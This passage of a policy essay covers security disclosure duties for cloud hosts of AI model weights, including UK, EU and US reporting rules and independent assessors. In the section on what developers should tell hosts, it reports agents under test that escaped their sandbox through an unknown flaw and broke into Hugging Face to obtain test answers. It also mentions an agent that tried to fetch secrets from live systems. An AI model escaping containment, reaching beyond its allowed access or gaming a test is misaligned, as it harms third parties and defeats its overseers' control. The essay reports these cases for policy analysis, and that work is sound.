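The network card also needs care. Running a provider's security functions on the card's own processor is a good way to separate the provider from its customers, but a misconfiguration can still weaken that separation. Nanos and colleagues checked only a handful of providers and found at least one server, at a provider they did not name, with a card set up so that the customer's side could reach the processor meant to control it. CoreWeave's claim that this design makes the boundary a property of the hardware that "a misconfiguration cannot weaken" is therefore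 too strong. Before loading any weights onto a used server, a developer should ask for proof that the provider has reinstalled the card's software and firmware, and check whatever firmware versions it can read.

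## Disclosure duties proposed for AI infrastructure

Contracts, audit reports and a developer's own tests leave out information that only the cloud provider has, and several proposals would legally require providers to disclose it. Most would send the information to a government or to the public. None of the main proposals would give a developer a daily list of the unpatched servers that hold its model weights.

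### The 2024 plan to regulate AI through its hosts

Early proposals aimed instead to help governments learn about developers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed four roles for computing providers: securers, who protect models from theft; record keepers, who track how much computing each customer uses; verifiers, who check who their customers are and whether a large job is, for example, a training run; and enforcers, who cut off customers that break the rules. Providers already had much of the necessary data from billing and basic measurements of chips, network traffic and power. A regulator could therefore learn about a frontier training run without anyone reading the developer's code.

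The proposal built on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' locations, and developers to report how they protected their model weights. It did not establish how to check the developers' reports, and Heim and colleagues suggested that hosts could help check them.

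That would be awkward for weight security, because the developer's protections depend partly on the host's own firmware and staff. Enforcement would also be awkward, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be cutting off their own competitors, even if a government wrote the rules. Heim and colleagues recognized that hosts would also need oversight and suggested spot checks and possibly licenses. But in their plan, information flows mainly from the host to the government.

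*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described a similar path, from reports on how data centers are used to inspections by regulators. In one technique, an auditor would send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. Similarly, an assessor could examine a host's patching in detail but give the customer only the answer it needs.

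### The Atlantic Council's recommendations

The main recommendation of the Atlantic Council's March 2026 brief is a government-backed system for sharing data on flaws in the clouds themselves. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the US president, would lead it. The data would include flaws below the critical level, common configuration mistakes and trends in attackers' methods. The system would prioritize flaws that several large providers share, because no existing system looks for them methodically.

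Such a system could help a developer that uses six hosts compare them. It would also help the hosts, since Google could check its own servers when Amazon found a flaw in software they both use. But the brief leaves open which contributions would be compulsory, and Anthropic would not learn from this kind of public data when Amazon had repaired the machines Anthropic rents.

The Atlantic Council also wants Congress to restore the Cyber Safety Review Board, with more staff, clearer criteria for choosing cases, and the power to subpoena evidence, which the old Board lacked. With that power, a board could have demanded Oracle's records in 2025. If Congress creates a separate board for AI incidents, the Council wants it to cover cloud incidents as well. Such reviews take months, so they would help a developer choose its next host more than deal with a break-in under way.

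A third recommendation is an information-sharing center for AI, first proposed in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the government's AI testing center and the National Cyber Director. A host could use the center to warn developers that a hacking group was probing management controllers, for example, but it would have much less reason to disclose that its own controllers were overdue for repair. The Atlantic Council also calls for a lasting renewal of the 2015 law that protects companies when they share threat information.

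Finally, the brief recommends that the United States and Britain align their rules on cloud flaws and incidents, then extend the arrangement to the EU. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the British government plans to limit international sharing under its new cyber bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes the United States. Those limits would leave room for the arrangement the brief proposes.

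### Britain's bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill comes closest to giving customers a right to be told about their providers' security. It was still before Parliament in early December 2026. The House of Commons had considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to take up the bill again on December 7, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

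According to the UK government's *Incident reporting* (2025), a cloud provider would send its regulator a short notice within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident, giving the provider's name, the service affected and brief details. Within 72 hours it would send a fuller report on the incident's timing, nature and likely effects, so far as it knew them. Britain's cybersecurity agency would get both. The provider would then have to work out which customers the incident had probably harmed, and tell them what happened and why it thought they were affected. According to Business Quarter, it would also have to keep them informed as the incident developed.

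Current British rules don't require a provider to report an intruder who has got into a network but not yet disrupted the service. The bill would require a report if the effect was likely to be significant, and the provider would have to consider whether anyone had compromised customers' data. A theft of model weights should therefore be reportable even if it doesn't disrupt the service, which would be an important improvement on the standard contracts.

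A cloud provider would have to report an incident only if it had actually affected the operation or security of the provider's systems, so the provider could argue that it need not report a flaw that nobody is known to have exploited. Data center operators would also have to report incidents that could have had a significant impact. Their test would apply to sites of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if the company uses the site only for its own computing, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*.

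The bill's reach is also limited for American developers. Cloud incidents must be reported only if they affect at least part of the United Kingdom, and Colossus 1, Project Rainier and OpenAI's planned Ohio campus are all in the United States. The reporting duties will not start when the bill becomes law. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* lists them among the measures that need further regulations, which will also define a "significant" impact.

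The British government has since turned to AI incidents. In October, the minister for AI told Parliament that the government was considering how organizations could identify and report near misses (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). A week later, the government proposed an amendment to the bill. According to Miller, in *Cyber security*, it would allow the government to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, but reporting of near misses would remain voluntary. Miller's company, HelmGuard, caught one of its agents trying to fetch secrets from live systems, but its defenses stopped the agent, so there was no incident to report.

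Miller, who works in the security industry, considers the amendment too narrow and reports that the minister could not immediately give an example of what it would cover. But Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Neither criticism concerns the companies that host the models.

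A separate British plan, announced in December, would require medium and large companies to report ransomware attacks within 72 hours, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Cybersicherheit* (2026). Under this plan, companies would not have to report the theft of a model if the thief demanded no ransom.

### Slow progress in the EU and the United States

Some EU countries are still putting NIS2's reporting rules into national law. France's National Assembly approved its version on November 17, 2026, about two years late, and a joint committee of both chambers still has to agree on the text. ChannelNews' *L’Assemblée nationale adopte la loi Résilience en première lecture* (2026) reports that companies would file reports through a single desk shared by four French agencies. Fines could reach €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

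The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, enforced from 2027, will require makers of digital products to provide ways to disclose flaws. This could help hosts learn sooner about weaknesses in servers and network cards, but the Act doesn't require hosts to tell their tenants.

In the United States, the newest reporting laws are state laws that apply to AI developers. Illinois has joined California and New York with SB 315. All three states require developers to report "critical safety incidents" and define the term identically. A cloud provider that only rents out machines has no duty under these laws.

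### Four possible recipients

A disclosure law has to specify who receives the information. The table compares disclosure to the public, to a regulator, to the customer under a confidentiality agreement, and to an independent assessor who examines the host but reports only conclusions.

| Recipient | What the host discloses | Who checks it | What an attacker could gain | What happens if the host refuses |
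|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Repaired flaws and past breaches, with dates | Outside researchers, where they can | Clues to similar flaws at other hosts | Bad publicity, or a fine if the law sets one |
| Regulator | Serious incidents, plus whatever the regulator demands | Regulator's inspectors | Many hosts' weaknesses, if someone breaks into the regulator | Fines or orders |
| Customer | Repair dates, settings and access records for the customer's own machines | Customer, partly through its own tests | A list of weak machines, if the customer leaks it | Withheld payments, if the contract allows them |
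| Assessor | Any records, staff and sites within the agreed scope | Assessor | Little from the conclusions, a great deal from the working notes | A published statement that the host refused |

The customer can act fastest, because a developer that learns about 50 unrepaired servers can move its weights off them the same day, while a regulator would have to pass on the warning or order a repair. Providers' best reasons for secrecy also apply least when they disclose to a single customer. But a small developer may lack the bargaining power to get this information without a law, or the staff to use it.

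A regulator can compel answers and warn other hosts that may have the same flaw, but the information may go no further. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that reports kept inside a state agency with little authority take up companies' time without doing much good. They are writing about developers' reports, but the same would be true of a host's. Under the British bill, regulators could tell the public or particular organizations about an incident if that was necessary to prevent similar ones, subject to strict tests that protect the reporting company.

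Public disclosure helps developers that are too small to negotiate, and it lets everyone compare cloud providers, but it is unsuitable for flaws that haven't been fixed. An assessor is most useful for shared systems, such as the identity service. But developers have to trust the assessor's judgment, so it matters who appoints and pays the assessor.

Disclosures to these recipients can complement one another. The host could send machine records to its customers, report serious incidents to a regulator, give an assessor access to its shared systems, and publish each serious flaw after fixing it.

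### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Independent assessors already work this way inside two developers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six staff members at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

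OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

The arrangements show that companies with very valuable secrets can give outsiders access without publishing everything the outsiders see. Hosts could hardly claim that their firmware records are more sensitive than an unreleased frontier model. But these assessors examine only the developers. METR's staff might read Anthropic's information about Amazon's security, if Anthropic's contract with Amazon permits it, but their access to Anthropic does not let them enter an Amazon data center or inspect a management controller.

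A host would also need assessors with different skills, including people who understand firmware, data center networks and physical security. They should review every subcontractor that handles the machines. The host should be allowed to redact building names and technical details, but not failure counts, dates or the assessor's overall conclusion. If Amazon could redact the number of late repairs as confidential, the report would omit the fact that developers most needed.

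British leaders have also called for independent checks, though again mainly on developers. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants outside experts to verify that developers are managing their risks, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Narayan promised to explore how British hardware expertise could help verify important claims about how AI systems are developed and run. Those claims could cover the hardware the systems run on, but the statement gives no details.

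### What developers should tell their hosts

Hosts also need some information from developers, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of agents built on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful, unreleased one. It had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet connection.

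On July 16, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had carried out an attack on it from start to finish. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the attack came from its own agents. They had used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test they were taking. Apparently, nobody had told them to do this.

OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to report any of this. The California, New York and Illinois laws cover four kinds of incident, according to Arnold and Llerena of the legal research group LawAI. Three require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth applies when a model uses deception against its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

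All these conditions have to hold at once, and each is open to argument here. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts do not establish that they tried to hide it. The test was meant to provoke hacking, though not hacking of a real company. The financial harm was limited and nobody was hurt, so the hardest condition to establish would be that the incident demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often can't settle such questions before an investigation, which the report is meant to start. They would require reports of the most worrying events, such as model theft or loss of control, even when no harm has followed.

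The argument applies directly to rented clusters. The agents attacked Hugging Face over the internet, but a similar agent on shared equipment could attack another tenant. A host can't prepare for that if it doesn't know that a customer is testing hacking agents with their safeguards off. A reasonable contract would require the developer to warn the host before such a test, identify the machines involved, and report any escape within hours. The host could then isolate those machines beforehand and save its network records afterward. It might also be more willing to disclose information about its own security if it received these disclosures in return.

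### One flaw, from discovery to notice

The storage flaw described earlier shows how a law might combine reports to the four recipients. The hyperscalers' standard contracts don't require a host to report this flaw. The exposure begins on March 1. The host finds the flaw on March 20 and repairs it on March 22, but its logs go back only to March 6. The dates below assume a law that counts the flaw itself as reportable.

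| Date | Who receives information | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| March 21 | Developers with weights on the service; regulator | Component, severity, start of the exposure, and how far back the logs go |
| March 22 | The same developers | Confirmation that the host has repaired the systems holding their files |
| March 23 | Developers and regulator | Results of the log search, including the gap from March 1 to March 5 |
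| April 21 | Developers and regulator | Assessor's conclusion on whether the repair worked and the dates are accurate |
| May 21 | Public | CVE number, severity, dates and the gap in the logs |

The developer gets its first notice a day before the repair, and can use the time to move its weights or re-encrypt them with a key that the storage service can't reach. It can also stop its own logs from expiring. If it keeps logs for 30 days, the ones it has on March 21 go back to February 19 and cover the whole exposure, including the five days missing from the host's logs. The developer can search them for requests from unfamiliar accounts, but it may still find nothing, since a flaw that bypasses permissions might also bypass the log.

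A slower notice could make the search impossible. The median delay in the eight Google bulletins was 91 days after the repair. With that delay, the developer would first hear about the flaw on June 21, when its logs would go back only to May 22, two months after the exposure ended. The British timetable is much faster, but under it the provider reports to the regulator first. Customers might not hear about the flaw until after the 72-hour report, or might hear nothing if the provider decided that a flaw nobody had exploited was not an incident.

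In this design, the regulator also asks other hosts on March 23 whether they use the same component. They then have almost two months to repair it before the public entry appears.

The assessor's other job is to catch a host that stays silent. It can do this by comparing repair tickets with the notices that developers received. Suppose a host repairs 400 serious flaws in a year and fails to report 20 of them. If the assessor checks 60 repairs at random, the chance of finding at least one unreported flaw is about:

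1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

A host that hid one repair in 20 would therefore have about a 95 percent chance of getting caught each year, provided its list of repairs was complete. The regulator could then fine it for the missing notices, separately from any penalty for the flaw.

### Cost, leaks, box-ticking and the effect on smaller hosts

The British government estimates that its bill will cost less than £150 million a year across all the sectors it covers, including hospitals, energy companies and data centers. The estimate does not give a separate figure for notifying customers, and developers would want more detail than the bill requires. Even so, it suggests that reporting is cheap compared with AI contracts worth tens of billions of dollars.

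The complaint about duplicate reports is more reasonable. Microsoft has asked the British government not to regulate a cloud provider's own data centers separately from its cloud service, since both sets of duties would cover the same operations. Lawmakers could let hosts file one report through a shared desk, as France plans to do, which would avoid duplication without reducing what hosts disclose. To reduce the reporting burden further, Arnold and Llerena suggest accepting a brief notice during an emergency and a full account afterward.

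Besides the danger of leaks, a disclosure law would create an opening for fraud. Genuine security warnings often ask the reader to change a password or check an account, just as fake ones do. Business Quarter reports that 46 percent of British adults surveyed by the email company Exclaimer had doubted whether a message they received was genuine. A forged notice could do serious damage if it persuaded a developer to move its weights in a hurry. The host and developer should agree on a channel in advance, and the developer should confirm any urgent instruction through a second one.

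Box-ticking is harder to prevent. A host could meet every deadline with reports that contain almost nothing, and the state laws on AI incidents require little more than a date and a short summary. Arnold and Llerena point out that a badly written duty can even discourage companies from looking for problems, because a company that must disclose only what its risk assessments find has a reason to do fewer of them. Similarly, a host could keep logs for only 14 days and truthfully report no sign of misuse. The law should therefore set a minimum period for keeping logs and require hosts to state any gaps, and an assessor should check both.

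New duties could also favor the largest providers, which already have compliance departments. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected their proposals to have little effect on competition, because they applied only to providers able to run very large AI jobs. That reasoning is still fairly sound for frontier hosting. Nscale, with a $45 billion contract, can afford to report on its patching. But Britain's 1-megawatt threshold is much lower, and would include sites hundreds of times smaller than the 460-megawatt campus Nscale is building for Anthropic.

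Exempting small hosts altogether would be a mistake, because a thief would look for the weakest host. A better threshold would be based on what the machines hold. Any host with a frontier model's weights would have the full duties, whatever its size, and a small data center without them would have few or none. Disclosure might even help some neoclouds compete, since a new company with good repair records could show them to customers who now choose Amazon or Google partly on reputation.
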